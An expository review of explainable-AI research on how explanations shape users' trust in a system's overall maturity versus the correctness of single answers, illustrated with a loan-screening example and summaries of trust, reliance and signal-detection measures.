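# How AI explanations affect trust in a system's maturity and in the correctness of its answers

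## Trusting a system and trusting an answer

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to give people understandable reasons for a system's outputs. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) traces this aim to programs of the 1970s and 1980s that worked from explicit rules, and whose designers wanted them to put their goals and strategies into words. Models that learn from data contain no such rules to read out, so researchers have developed separate methods for explaining them. Language models now also write explanations of their own answers. An explanation may change people's minds about the system, the answer in front of them, or both.

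### One refusal, two questions

Suppose a bank uses a model to screen loan applications. A woman applies, the model recommends refusal, and she and the loan officer both see a short explanation that her income is low for the amount she wants. The officer must decide whether the model is fit for screening loans at all, and whether this refusal is right. The first is a judgement of the model's *perceived maturity*, meaning whether the system as a whole seems reliable, competent and developed enough to use. The second is about *correctness*, meaning whether one particular answer is right, whatever the quality of the system that gave it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), an early and influential paper on explaining models, makes much the same distinction between trusting a model to behave reasonably once in use and trusting a single prediction enough to act on it.

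A good system still gets cases wrong. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, built a real version of the loan case from a public dataset of 614 applications. They held back a fifth of the data, about 123 applications, for testing. Their model was right on about 83% of these, which leaves roughly 21 errors. In one of the eight cases on which they tested participants, the model made such an error, rejecting with high confidence an application that the dataset marks as one to accept. The 83% figure is useful to a bank choosing a model, but a loan officer can't use it to tell which applications the model got wrong.

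A flawed system can also give correct answers. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, Sunny (2025) trained two models for a similar loan game. One was trained properly and reached about 90% accuracy. The other was trained on data in which 40% of the outcomes had been randomized, but it was still right about 65% of the time. A loan officer who learned of the flaw and reversed every recommendation would do much worse than one who followed them all.

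A high test score also does not establish that a system is fit for use. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a text classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on test data from the same source as its training data. It relied partly on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. Its accuracy fell to 57.3% on web pages collected separately. A version trained on cleaned data scored lower on the original test (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), which made it the better system to deploy.

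In the experiments, a loan decision counts as right if it matches the outcome in the dataset. A real bank never finds out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid, so the loan officer may have to judge a refusal without ever learning whether it was right.

### Trust, and two meanings of reliance

*Trust* is a user's confidence in a system or an answer, and researchers usually measure it with ratings. *Reliance* is whether the user follows the answer. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress this difference in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. They point out that trust and reliance do not rise and fall together, because people also rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload. A loan officer with forty files to clear may follow a system's recommendation to refuse a loan despite having little faith in it. A colleague who thinks highly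 of the system may still reopen the file, because a wrongful refusal would lose the bank a good customer.

*Over-trust* is having more confidence in a system or an answer than it deserves. An officer who feels certain of the refusal because "the model doesn't make mistakes" over-trusts a model that is wrong on one application in six. *Over-reliance* is the corresponding behaviour, following wrong answers. Ibrahim and colleagues also use the term for handing over decisions that a person should have kept. Over-trust can go unnoticed for a long time. If this refusal is right, the officer's excess confidence does no visible harm, and a study that counts only the wrong answers people follow will miss it.

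The literature also uses "reliance" for a model's dependence on its inputs, as distinct from a user's reliance on the model. The *model's actual reliance* is the set of inputs that determine its output, which may differ from those listed in an explanation. Suppose the refusal depended on the district where the applicant wants to buy. The model would have approved the loan in a different district, but a higher income would not have changed its decision. The explanation on the officer's screen mentions only income, so the officer relies on the model with a mistaken idea of why it refused the loan.

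Two further terms describe that gap. *Faithfulness* is how far an explanation reflects what the model actually relied on, and *plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to a person. The low-income explanation is plausible but unfaithful. An explanation that named the district would be faithful, but the officer might find it a bad reason to refuse anyone. Correctness is separate from both. If the applicant can't afford the loan, the refusal is right even though the explanation is unfaithful. A faithful explanation can also accompany a wrong answer, as Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out for language models in *From Plausible to Actionable*. They add that plausibility depends on who is judging, since technical vocabulary that persuades a layperson may strike an expert as a sign of flawed reasoning.

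### What the applicant might see

An explanation of the refusal can take several forms, and they give the applicant quite different information.

A *feature attribution* scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. She might see a bar chart with a long bar for income pointing towards refusal and a shorter one for her credit history pointing towards approval. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, a well-known attribution method. It makes many slightly altered copies of the application and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. The simple model's weights are the explanation. The simple model's *fidelity*, meaning how often it gives the same outputs as the model it explains, may be good near this application and poor elsewhere. Cau and Spano used another common method,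 SHAP, for their charts.

A *counterfactual explanation* states how the input would have to differ for the model to give another output. In an example from *Imaginative Thought*, a review that covers the psychology of such statements, the bank would have granted the loan if the customer had asked for $2,000 less. Researchers have written several hundred algorithms that generate counterfactuals. Cau and Spano showed three counterfactuals for each application, with the changed values highlighted. This is probably the most useful form of explanation for the applicant, since she can ask for less. It is less obviously helpful to the loan officer, because it shows what would change the model's decision for this applicant but not whether the model's threshold for approval is sensible.

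*Similar examples* are other applications like hers. Cau and Spano showed the three nearest applications in the training data, together with the model's own predictions for them. If the model also predicted refusal for all three, the officer learns that it treats like cases alike, which is some evidence about the system, but not whether any of the four refusals was right. The same experiment also included a *rule*, an if-then statement ("if income is below this and the loan above that, refuse") with figures for how often the rule predicts the model's output and how many applications it covers.

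Language models have made two more forms common. A *written rationale* is a justification in ordinary prose, such as a paragraph explaining that the requested sum would strain the applicant's budget. A *reasoning trace* is the text a language model produces before its final answer, which might compare her income with the repayments before a refusal. Either can read like the notes of a careful human underwriter. Herrewijnen and colleagues caution that a language model generates explanations by the same process as answers, with no separate access to what went on inside it, so fluent prose is weak evidence of faithfulness.

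### Two hopes for one explanation

People who build explanations into AI systems generally have two aims. The first is to get users to accept the system. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that users will not use a model they do not trust. Mueller and colleagues also list persuasion among the goals of explanation, provided it follows from an understanding of how the system works and where it can fail. The second aim is to expose errors, so that users reject bad answers and bad systems.

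In an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, fewer people trusted a flawed system after seeing explanations of its predictions. The researchers deliberately trained a poor classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, and asked whether they would trust the algorithm to work well in the real world. This question was about the system as a whole rather than any single prediction. Ten students said they would trust it, but only three did after seeing explanations that marked the snow. The students seem to have noticed the problem, since the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. However, the sample was small and expert, and no comparison group answered the question twice without seeing explanations.

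Later results have been less encouraging. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) tests the assumption that sound explanations should raise confidence and faulty ones should lower it. Participants saw a strong image model's predictions with accurate, misleading or random explanations. None of the explanations significantly changed participants' accuracy at the task or their trust in the predictions. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* reviews 20 papers on explainability and reports more trust and reliance in several studies but no gain in trust in some others.

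Even when an explanation changes people's minds, it may help them judge the system without helping them judge whether its answer is correct. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example, which they did not test on users, of an image model that labels an acoustic guitar as electric. The explanation highlights the fretboard, and they argue that this increases trust in the classifier despite the wrong label, because the mistake is reasonable. That seems fair as a judgement about the system, since a model that identifies guitars by their fretboards is better than one that relies on the background, but the label is still wrong. The loan officer has the same problem. Low income is a sensible ground for refusal, so the explanation is a reason to trust the model. But if the applicant has savings that the form never asked about, the refusal is still wrong, and nothing in the explanation shows this.

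An example shows why the two hopes are easy to confuse. Suppose a model is right on 83 of 100 applications, and an officer follows 70% of its recommendations and does the opposite on the rest, with no ability to tell the good ones from the bad. The officer decides about 63 cases correctly. If explanations raise the share followed to 90%, again without regard to which recommendations are right, correct decisions rise to about 76, but the officer also follows about 15 wrong recommendations instead of 12. The explanations have increased the officer's *acceptance bias*, a general readiness to accept answers, right or wrong. They have not improved *discrimination*, which is how well a user tells the system's right answers from its wrong ones. Correct decisions rose only because the model is usually right, and they would not have risen with a model that was right half the time.

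To help users tell correct answers from incorrect ones, an explanation has to give them something they can check. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* reports from earlier research that the benefit of explanations depends largely on whether users can verify the output, and that explanations can increase confidence without making judgements more accurate. An officer can check a misread income figure against a payslip, but it is much harder to check whether an income of that size is too low for this applicant.

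### Asking users about maturity

There does not appear to be an established scale for measuring how mature users think an AI system is. The nearest common term is "readiness", which usually describes something else. In *Ready for What?*, a survey by Wang, Adel and colleagues (2026), 982 participants rated readiness for 17 challenges in AI and robotics, but the word there meant how well prepared and resourced the community was. The older Technology Readiness Index, which Wang and colleagues discuss, measures a person's inclination to embrace new technology. A bank could be well prepared and resourced, and its staff inclined to embrace new technology, while its loan model was still half finished.

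In *On a Scale of 1 to 5*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues found few validated scales for any user perception of AI, not just maturity. Researchers often adapted or invented questions as they needed them. Evidence about perceived maturity therefore has to come from related measures. Some studies measure perceived competence and dependability. In *The context of AI transformation*, for instance, people rate whether a tool "has the features necessary to complete key tasks" and, separately, how likely they are to recommend it. Other studies measure support for deployment. Participants in *Better Together?* (2024) decided whether to deploy a system, yes or no, before and after they read explanations, and *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) asked people whether they would support using a sales-forecasting model.

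These stand-ins are not interchangeable with one another or with a user's understanding of the system. In the forecasting study, explanations helped people see why the model made large errors but did not change their trust in it or their support for using it. In an emergency-care pilot, *Feasibility of a multimodal AI-based clinical assessment platform in emergency care*, participants rated the system 4.12 out of 5 for being understandable and predictable but only 3.62 for competence and reliability. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), visual explanations significantly raised users' ratings of a system's reliability but not of its accuracy. Both ratings were about the system as a whole, so they do not show whether those users became better at spotting a wrong answer.

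## How studies measure trust in a system and in its answers

Researchers can measure how an explanation affects a loan officer's trust in a model by asking the officer to rate the model or by observing which recommendations the officer follows. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) calls these perceived and demonstrated trust, and notes that perceived trust has received more attention. Ratings usually concern the system as a whole. Behaviour on individual cases can show whether the officer distinguishes correct recommendations from incorrect ones, but only if researchers count how often the officer follows each kind.

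### Trust questionnaires

*To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that about 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires. *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) presents a questionnaire written for explainable AI, in which people rate their agreement with eight statements on a five-point scale. One statement is "The outputs of the [tool] are very predictable." Another is "I am wary of the [tool]", and agreeing with it counts against trust. Others cover whether the tool works quickly, whether it does better than a novice and whether the person likes using it for decisions.

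These statements come close to measuring perceived maturity, since they cover reliability, competence and willingness to use the system. None is about a particular answer. One includes the words "I can count on it to be correct all the time", and an officer who knows that the loan model is wrong on one application in six should disagree with it. Strong agreement would suggest over-trust, yet it raises the score like any other favourable response.

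Jian and colleagues published the most common questionnaire in 2000 for automation in general, and researchers often adapt it by replacing "system" with "AI". Scharowski and colleagues tested this scale and Hoffman's on 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched one video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot, and the AI failed in one of the two. The failing car seemed not to slow for a pedestrian at a crosswalk, and the failing chatbot stated that 50 is bigger than 5000. Responses to Hoffman's eight statements were consistent enough to treat as measuring a single attitude. Jian's twelve statements split into trust and distrust, and two of them fitted poorly. A single score from the Jian scale therefore mixes two attitudes that a person can hold at once. For example, an officer might find the loan model dependable and still suspect that it is unfair to some applicants.

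The participants only watched the videos and made no decisions, so the study supports the Hoffman scale as a measure of attitude but doesn't show that it predicts behaviour. Improvised trust questions lack even this support. Scharowski and colleagues add that researchers often use such questions in only one study, which makes results hard to compare.

### Accuracy estimates, deployment and delegation

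Some studies ask people how often they think the system is right. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) uses these estimates as an indirect measure of trust. Unlike a trust rating of, say, 4.2 out of 5, an estimate can be compared with the system's actual accuracy. If the officer thinks the loan model is right 95% of the time and it is actually right 83% of the time, the officer overestimates its accuracy by 12 percentage points.

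Asking whether people would deploy a system is probably the closest studies come to asking directly about its maturity. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), 54 participants saw photographs of dogs with a model's predicted breeds and feature attributions, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale to external customers. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) asked 200 people a similar question, with answers ranging from "Definitely Not" to "Definitely", and also asked for their reasons. The reasons matter because someone can reject a faulty model without noticing its fault, for instance because it mislabeled one dog.

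In delegation questions, people choose whether to do a task themselves or give it to the AI. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) distinguishes delegating before seeing the AI's output from adopting its answer afterwards. People who delegate before seeing an answer can only base that choice on their view of the system and the task. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people who believed more strongly that the AI would be right were more likely to delegate decisions to it. This link was weakest for questions about images, where most people delegated regardless. Participants also changed their beliefs only about half as much as the evidence warranted, so a choice to delegate may reflect an outdated opinion of the system.

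Trust and delegation can be closely linked when researchers ask about both at the same time. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), 56 people rated their trust after each AI response and said how far they would delegate, over 392 trials in total. They chose full delegation in 48 trials, and in 45 of those they rated their trust at one of the top two of five levels. However, they only said what they would do, and people may be more careful when a mistake has consequences for them.

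### The 2026 scale of perceived predictability

A user who thinks a system is mature presumably expects to know what it will do. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) introduces a six-item scale that measures only how far a user feels able to predict a system's behaviour. Two items cover predictability overall ("The system behaves in a predictable manner"), two cover whether the user has seen enough of the system, and two cover whether its behaviour has a consistent pattern and reasons that the user can make out.

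The researchers began by asking 40 crowdworkers what it meant to understand or predict an AI system, and drew up 60 candidate statements. Six experts rated these for relevance and clarity, which cut the list to 40. Another 25 people put the statements into their own words and explained their ratings, and the researchers used their comments to cut the list to 12. Finally, 200 people each saw examples from one of five fictional programs and rated the 12 statements. The programs sorted coloured shapes into two classes, some more consistently than others. The researchers kept six statements, and responses to these were highly consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha was 0.96, where 1 is the maximum). Scores also differed across the five programs, although only six of the ten pairs differed significantly.

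A second study, also with 200 people, compared how predictable a program seemed with how well people could actually predict it. Participants saw 20 restaurant reviews that a simple program had classed as positive or negative. Half of its answers were wrong, partly because it mishandled negation. Some participants saw the important words highlighted, some saw bar charts of the same scores and some saw no explanation. They then predicted the program's output for new sentences. The program seemed more predictable with highlighting than with bar charts, but the form of explanation made no significant difference to how well people predicted. Adding random noise to the program made predictions worse but did not lower perceived predictability.

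Schuff and colleagues report that, after accounting for trust and other factors in a statistical model, users with higher scores on their scale were better at predicting what the system would do. In the same model, users who trusted the system more were worse at predicting it. The plain correlation between score and success was only 0.05, so a high score is weak evidence that a particular user can predict what the system will do.

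Participants also had to predict the program's output whether or not it was right, so success at this task differs from judging correctness. A user who has learned that the program ignores the word "not" can predict many of its errors and has good reason to think it isn't ready for use. Some of the crowdworkers associated slight unpredictability with a better or more powerful system. The scale therefore measures one part of perceived maturity, and its scores could occasionally rise when overall perceived maturity falls.

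### Agreement and switching

The simplest answer-level measure is the *agreement fraction*, the share of cases in which the user's final decision matches the AI's. It can easily overstate trust, because users can reach the same decision as the AI without relying on it. If their errors were unrelated, an officer who was right on 75% of applications would agree with the 83%-accurate loan model on about two thirds of them without ever seeing its answers.

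To remove this overlap, many experiments have people decide first, then show them the AI's answer and let them revise. The *switch fraction* is how often they change their decision. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance similarly, as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own choice. However, deciding first may change how people treat the advice. Someone who has just committed to "approve" may be more reluctant to accept "refuse" than someone who sees the file and the recommendation together.

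Researchers still need to separate right advice from wrong to learn how switching relates to correctness. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants with no experience of AI who read text explanations switched to the AI's answer 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% of the time when it was wrong. Participants with AI experience switched less often in both cases, but the gap was much wider. They switched 51.1% of the time when the AI was right and 36.9% of the time when it was wrong.

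Two common measures capture this split. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people who were wrong at first switch to the AI's right answer. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people who were right at first keep their answer when the AI is wrong. Other studies report related measures, such as positive and negative consultations or a "false trust" rate.

### Discrimination and acceptance bias

A pair of rates is awkward to interpret when both rise together. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, turns the pair into one number for discrimination and one for acceptance bias. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to AI advice in this way. Let H be the share of the AI's right answers that the user accepts and F the share of its wrong answers that the user accepts. Then

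d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 0.50 gives 0, 0.84 gives about 1, and 0.16 gives about −1.

The theory assumes that each answer leaves the user with an impression of how likely it is to be right, and that the user accepts the answer if the impression is strong enough. Right answers leave stronger impressions on average than wrong ones, but the two ranges overlap. The first number, d', is the distance between the two averages, and it is 0 for a user who can't tell right answers from wrong ones. The second, c, measures how strong an impression the user needs to accept an answer. It is negative for users who tend to accept answers and positive for those who tend to reject them.

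In an example with invented figures, users do a yes/no task, so rejecting a wrong answer always leaves them with the right one. Without an explanation, they accept 70% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. With an explanation, they accept 90% of right answers and 77.6% of wrong ones. With a different explanation, included in the table for comparison, they accept 80% of right answers and 36% of wrong ones.

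| | H | F | d' | c | Correct decisions if the AI is right on 80 of 100 | Correct decisions if the AI is right on 50 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.52 | −0.26 | 66 | 60 |
| Explanation that makes users readier to accept | 0.90 | 0.776 | 0.52 | −1.02 | 76 | 56 |
| Explanation that helps users spot errors | 0.80 | 0.36 | 1.20 | −0.24 | 77 | 72 |

With the better AI, the first explanation raises correct decisions from 66 to about 76. The user now accepts 72 of the 80 right answers instead of 56, but rejects only four or five of the 20 wrong ones instead of ten. The user's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones has not changed, so the gain comes only from accepting more answers, as it did for the loan officer who followed 90% of recommendations instead of 70%. With an AI that is right half the time, the same explanation lowers correct decisions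 from 60 to about 56. The explanation increases correct decisions only if the AI is right on more than about 58% of cases.

The second explanation works as its designers would hope, but with the better AI it produces almost the same team accuracy as the first. An experiment that reported only the number of correct decisions, 76 against 77, would not show the difference between them. Better team accuracy therefore doesn't prove that users can spot errors. A user who accepted every answer from the better AI would catch no errors but would still be right on 80 cases, more than with either explanation.

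Real data suggest that people are often poor at discriminating between right and wrong answers from an AI. Berger and colleagues combined ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and detecting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with a person's first answer, people adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time if it was right and kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong. These percentages give a d' of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly 0.6, so people discriminated weakly and leaned towards rejecting advice. In 16 conditions where the AI also explained itself, the researchers found no clear overall change in discrimination or bias.

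Applying the formulas to the 2025 switching rates gives a d' of about 0.11 for participants without AI experience and 0.36 for those with it. The inexperienced group also had a much stronger acceptance bias, with a c of about −0.7, compared with 0.2 for the experienced group.

Both calculations use only cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first. In an experiment that counts every answer, d' partly measures how good people are at the task. An experienced underwriter will accept many correct refusals and reject many wrong ones without reading the explanation. Researchers need a similar group who saw the same answers without the explanation before they can credit it with an improvement.

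Published values of d' and c are also comparable only when researchers define a signal in the same way. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of words contained a given theme, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. They counted a hit when a participant found a theme that was present, whatever the AI recommended. People who saw recommendations with explanations needed less evidence to decide that a theme was present than people who had no AI (c fell by 0.34). Neither d' nor overall accuracy differed significantly between conditions, which shows that AI support can shift people's standards without a significant change in accuracy. However, the shift in c reflects a greater readiness to report a theme, not a bias towards accepting the AI's recommendations.

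*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) counts a corrected error as a hit and a needlessly changed true statement as a false alarm. For accept-or-reject decisions, this leaves d' unchanged and reverses the sign of c. The paper also addresses the problem that z is infinite when F is 1, as happens when a participant sees only two wrong answers and accepts both. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, so 2 out of 2 becomes 2.5 out of 3, or 0.83. With so few wrong answers per participant, the result is still very rough, so a study needs many of them to measure discrimination well.

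### Why ratings and behaviour disagree

*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) found a mismatch between the trust people reported and the trust they showed in their behaviour. Later studies have found more varied relationships between the two, and some reasons for them.

Distrust can lead people to check an answer, and checking can lead them to accept it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a trust questionnaire were more likely to follow the AI's advice. They also used its explanations somewhat more often (correlation 0.26) and the underlying evidence somewhat less often (−0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". An agreement rate counts a wary officer who checks the payslip and then confirms the refusal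 the same as a trusting officer who confirms it without checking.

People also rely on systems for reasons other than trust, such as saving time. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted AI less than human experts but relied on it more. The researchers conclude from interviews and think-aloud sessions that trust depended on how students judged the source's knowledge, while reliance depended more on social factors, which made experts harder to approach.

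Another reason is that a questionnaire at the end of a session often measures trust in the whole system, while each decision concerns one answer. An officer could estimate the loan model's accuracy at exactly 83% and still accept all of its wrong recommendations. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) shortens the time between rating and decision by collecting a trust rating after every problem, and tests whether that rating predicts acceptance of the AI's advice on the next one. It also cites earlier findings that a person's general propensity to trust does not predict reliance. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, however, general trust in automation did predict delegation. This may be because delegating is a decision about the system, so it is closer to a general attitude than accepting a single answer is.

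### Inconsistent measures across studies

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. They found three competing schemes for classifying what users do. Ten studies used the "traditional" scheme, ten the "appropriateness" scheme and two the "dominance" scheme. The schemes can give the same behaviour very different names:

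| User's first answer | AI's answer | User's final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

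A user who corrects a mistake with the AI's help shows "appropriate reliance" in one classification scheme and a kind of "over-reliance" in another. The schemes also differ in how they classify users who were wrong from the start and received equally wrong advice. The traditional scheme counts them as over-relying, even though the AI may not have influenced them, so a hard task alone can produce a high over-reliance figure.

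The studies also differed in what they measured. Sixteen of the 22 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported over-reliance, and eight reported under-reliance, meaning the rejection of correct advice. So at least five reported over-reliance without under-reliance. Unless such a study measured in another way how often people followed correct advice, a fall in over-reliance could mean either that people got better at spotting errors or that they rejected more advice, right or wrong. Raees and Papangelis add that trust ratings can't show which happened, because a person may express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

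The wider literature is probably even less consistent, because the review left out experiments that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. Of the studies it included, 20 recruited novices and seven simulated the AI. Most of the measures also assume that an answer is either right or wrong and that the user accepts or rejects all of it. But a long answer from a language model may be partly wrong, and a user may keep only part of it. H and F then have no obvious values.

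## Explanations and the impression that a system is competent

A loan officer reads that the model recommends refusal because the applicant's income is low for the amount she wants. This explanation covers only one application, so the officer has to infer much more to conclude that the model is good at screening loans. The refusal is easy to follow, so the model itself may seem understandable to the officer. The mention of income and loan size suggests that the model can weigh them, and its method seems sound because a human underwriter would compare the same two figures. A model with the right abilities and a sound method seems competent, and the officer may go on to trust it and support its use.

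Each of these inferences can fail. Experiments have tested most of them, usually one or two at a time and with different measures.

### Ability ratings for an impaired system

Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, tested whether explanations help people notice a specific defect in AI systems that answer questions about pictures and give a one-sentence reason. For half of the test items, they removed the colour from the picture before giving it to the system. They kept only items that the system answered correctly in colour and incorrectly in grey, so that they could attribute every wrong answer to the missing colour. Participants always saw the picture in full colour and did not know about the change.

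One question was what season a photograph showed. With the colour picture, a system answered "summer" because the grass was green and the trees were casting shadows. With the grey picture, it answered "fall" because the trees were green and the grass was dry.

The study had 160 participants. Half saw only the AI's answers, and the other half also saw explanations. After each of 32 items, participants said whether the answer was correct. They also rated, from 1 to 5, whether the AI recognized colours, shapes and materials, whether it understood the scene and whether it was competent overall. If the explanations exposed the defect, people who read them should have given the AI lower ratings for colour and higher ratings for the rest. The table gives average ratings across the systems and picture sets.

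| | Wrong answers, no explanation | Wrong answers, explanation | Right answers, no explanation | Right answers, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizes colours | 1.74 | 2.20 | 4.45 | 4.43 |
| Recognizes shapes | 2.18 | 2.77 | 4.44 | 4.42 |
| Recognizes materials | 1.88 | 2.52 | 4.32 | 4.38 |
| Understands the scene | 1.96 | 2.44 | 4.48 | 4.40 |
| Is competent overall | 1.71 | 2.05 | 4.48 | 4.29 |

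When the answers were wrong, people who saw explanations gave significantly higher ratings on all five questions. Even the colour rating rose, although the system had received no colour information. People rated colour below the other abilities with or without explanations. The gap between colour and the average of the other three abilities was about 0.26 points without explanations and 0.37 with them, so explanations helped people diagnose the fault only slightly.

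The explanations did not persuade people that the wrong answers were right. Participants marked 88% of the wrong answers as incorrect when they saw no explanation and 90% when they saw one, and the difference was not significant. So people usually recognized the errors, but still thought the system was more competent when it explained its answers.

Part of the increase may be reasonable. A system that answers only "yes" reveals little about its abilities. If it adds that there is a large shiny cylinder, two metal spheres and a metal cube, it gives some evidence that it can recognize shapes and materials. Such evidence can't justify the higher rating for colour. Sieker and colleagues note that the systems seemed to guess colours from the question or the context, such as green for trees. Participants also noticed that the explanations for wrong answers did not fit the pictures, rating the match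 at only 1.5 to 2.0 out of 5, but they rated the fluency of the explanations at about 3.3 to 3.5. Fluent wording may therefore have improved their impression of the systems even when the content was visibly wrong.

Sieker and colleagues conclude that explanations generally increase perceived competence whatever the system's actual performance, but their results for right answers don't support this. Average competence ratings for right answers were slightly lower with explanations, mainly because ratings for one system, PJ-X, fell from 4.50 to 3.71. Participants found PJ-X's explanations less consistent with the pictures than those of the other systems. A poor explanation can apparently make a system seem less competent even when its answer is right. Overall, the gap in perceived competence between right and wrong answers shrank from 2.8 points to 2.2 with explanations, so the ratings reflected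 performance less closely.

These are ratings of competence after single answers from a mixture of systems, so they are only a rough stand-in for perceived maturity. Ratings for wrong answers also remained low. A rating of 2.05 out of 5 is higher than 1.71, but few people would deploy a system based on that rating.

### Explanations that make sense to people

If people judge a system by whether its reasons resemble their own, strange reasons should make it seem worse even when its answers are equally good. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, using 60 students and a simulated classifier of cat and dog photographs. One group saw only the classifier's labels. A second also saw highlighting on features a person would use, such as eyes, ears and snouts. A third saw highlighting on the background or on nondescript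 patches of fur.

The researchers drew the highlighting by hand and tested it on 14 people, revising or dropping any example that did not clearly seem sensible or senseless. Within each group, some students saw a classifier that was right on 95% of the 40 photographs, and the others saw one that was right on 70%. Because anyone can tell a cat from a dog, the students could see every error.

Nourani and colleagues measured perceived accuracy by asking the students to predict whether the classifier would be right about each of 50 new photographs, and then to estimate its accuracy as a percentage. Students who had seen senseless highlighting predicted significantly fewer correct answers than students who had seen sensible highlighting or no explanation. They also gave significantly lower percentage estimates than students who had seen no explanation. Sensible highlighting did not raise either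 measure above its level without explanations.

In this experiment, a bad explanation did harm and a good one made no detectable difference. There were only about ten students for each combination of accuracy and explanation, so the researchers could have missed a modest benefit. The students had also watched the classifier succeed or fail 40 times and could estimate its accuracy fairly well without help, which may have left little room for a good explanation to improve their estimates. Sieker's participants had much less to go on because they rated competence after one answer at a time. An explanation probably has more influence on people who have seen little of a system's record.

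The students who saw senseless highlighting were wrong to doubt the classifier's accuracy, because it had performed as well for them as for everyone else. Doubting its maturity would be more reasonable. A classifier that really identifies dogs by the trees behind them may fail on photographs taken indoors, just as the wolf classifier in the experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues depended on snow. But the students could not know whether the highlighting was faithful, and an explanation with low fidelity could make a sound model seem incompetent.

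### Violated expectations and perceived competence

When people can't easily check an answer, they may compare it with the answer they expected. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), studied how this comparison affects perceived competence. They collected data in 2022 from 218 people, who read the CVs of six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. With each CV, participants saw an algorithm's estimate of how well the applicant suited the job, from 0 to 100%, and then gave their own. Three of the estimates were accurate by the standard of a panel of graduate students in organizational psychology. The other three understated the applicant's suitability by 40%.

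Participants rated the system's competence at 2.89 out of 5 after the accurate estimates and 2.71 after the inaccurate ones. The difference was significant but small given the size of the errors. After each applicant, the researchers also asked participants whether the algorithm had returned a value they expected. They then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect of accuracy on competence ratings was explained by whether the values matched participants' expectations.

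Accurate estimates lowered expectation violation by 0.62 points on a five-point scale. Each extra point of violation was associated with a competence rating 0.37 points lower. Multiplying these figures gives an indirect increase in perceived competence, through expectations, of about 0.23 points. The total effect was 0.18 points, which leaves a direct effect of −0.05 that did not differ significantly from zero. Expectations could therefore account for the whole effect of accuracy on perceived competence.

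The analysis can't establish that violated expectations caused the lower ratings, because Hunsicker and colleagues varied accuracy but only measured expectations. Someone who already thought the algorithm incompetent might have been more inclined to call its estimates unexpected. In the plan the researchers registered before the study, perceived competence was the link between accuracy and trust. They gave that role to expectation violation later, while writing the paper.

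Half of the participants also saw a bar chart explaining each estimate. It showed how work experience, education, final grade, office software skills and English had raised or lowered the score. For the inaccurate estimates, the researchers made the bars wrong too. One chart showed an applicant's final grade strongly lowering the score, although the CV gave an above-average grade, so anyone who compared the two could have noticed that something was wrong.

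The charts made people feel they understood the algorithm better, raising their ratings from 2.58 to 3.04 out of 5. The charts did not make inaccurate estimates more surprising, and they had almost no relation to perceived competence (correlation −0.04). So people can feel that they understand a system better without thinking it is more capable.

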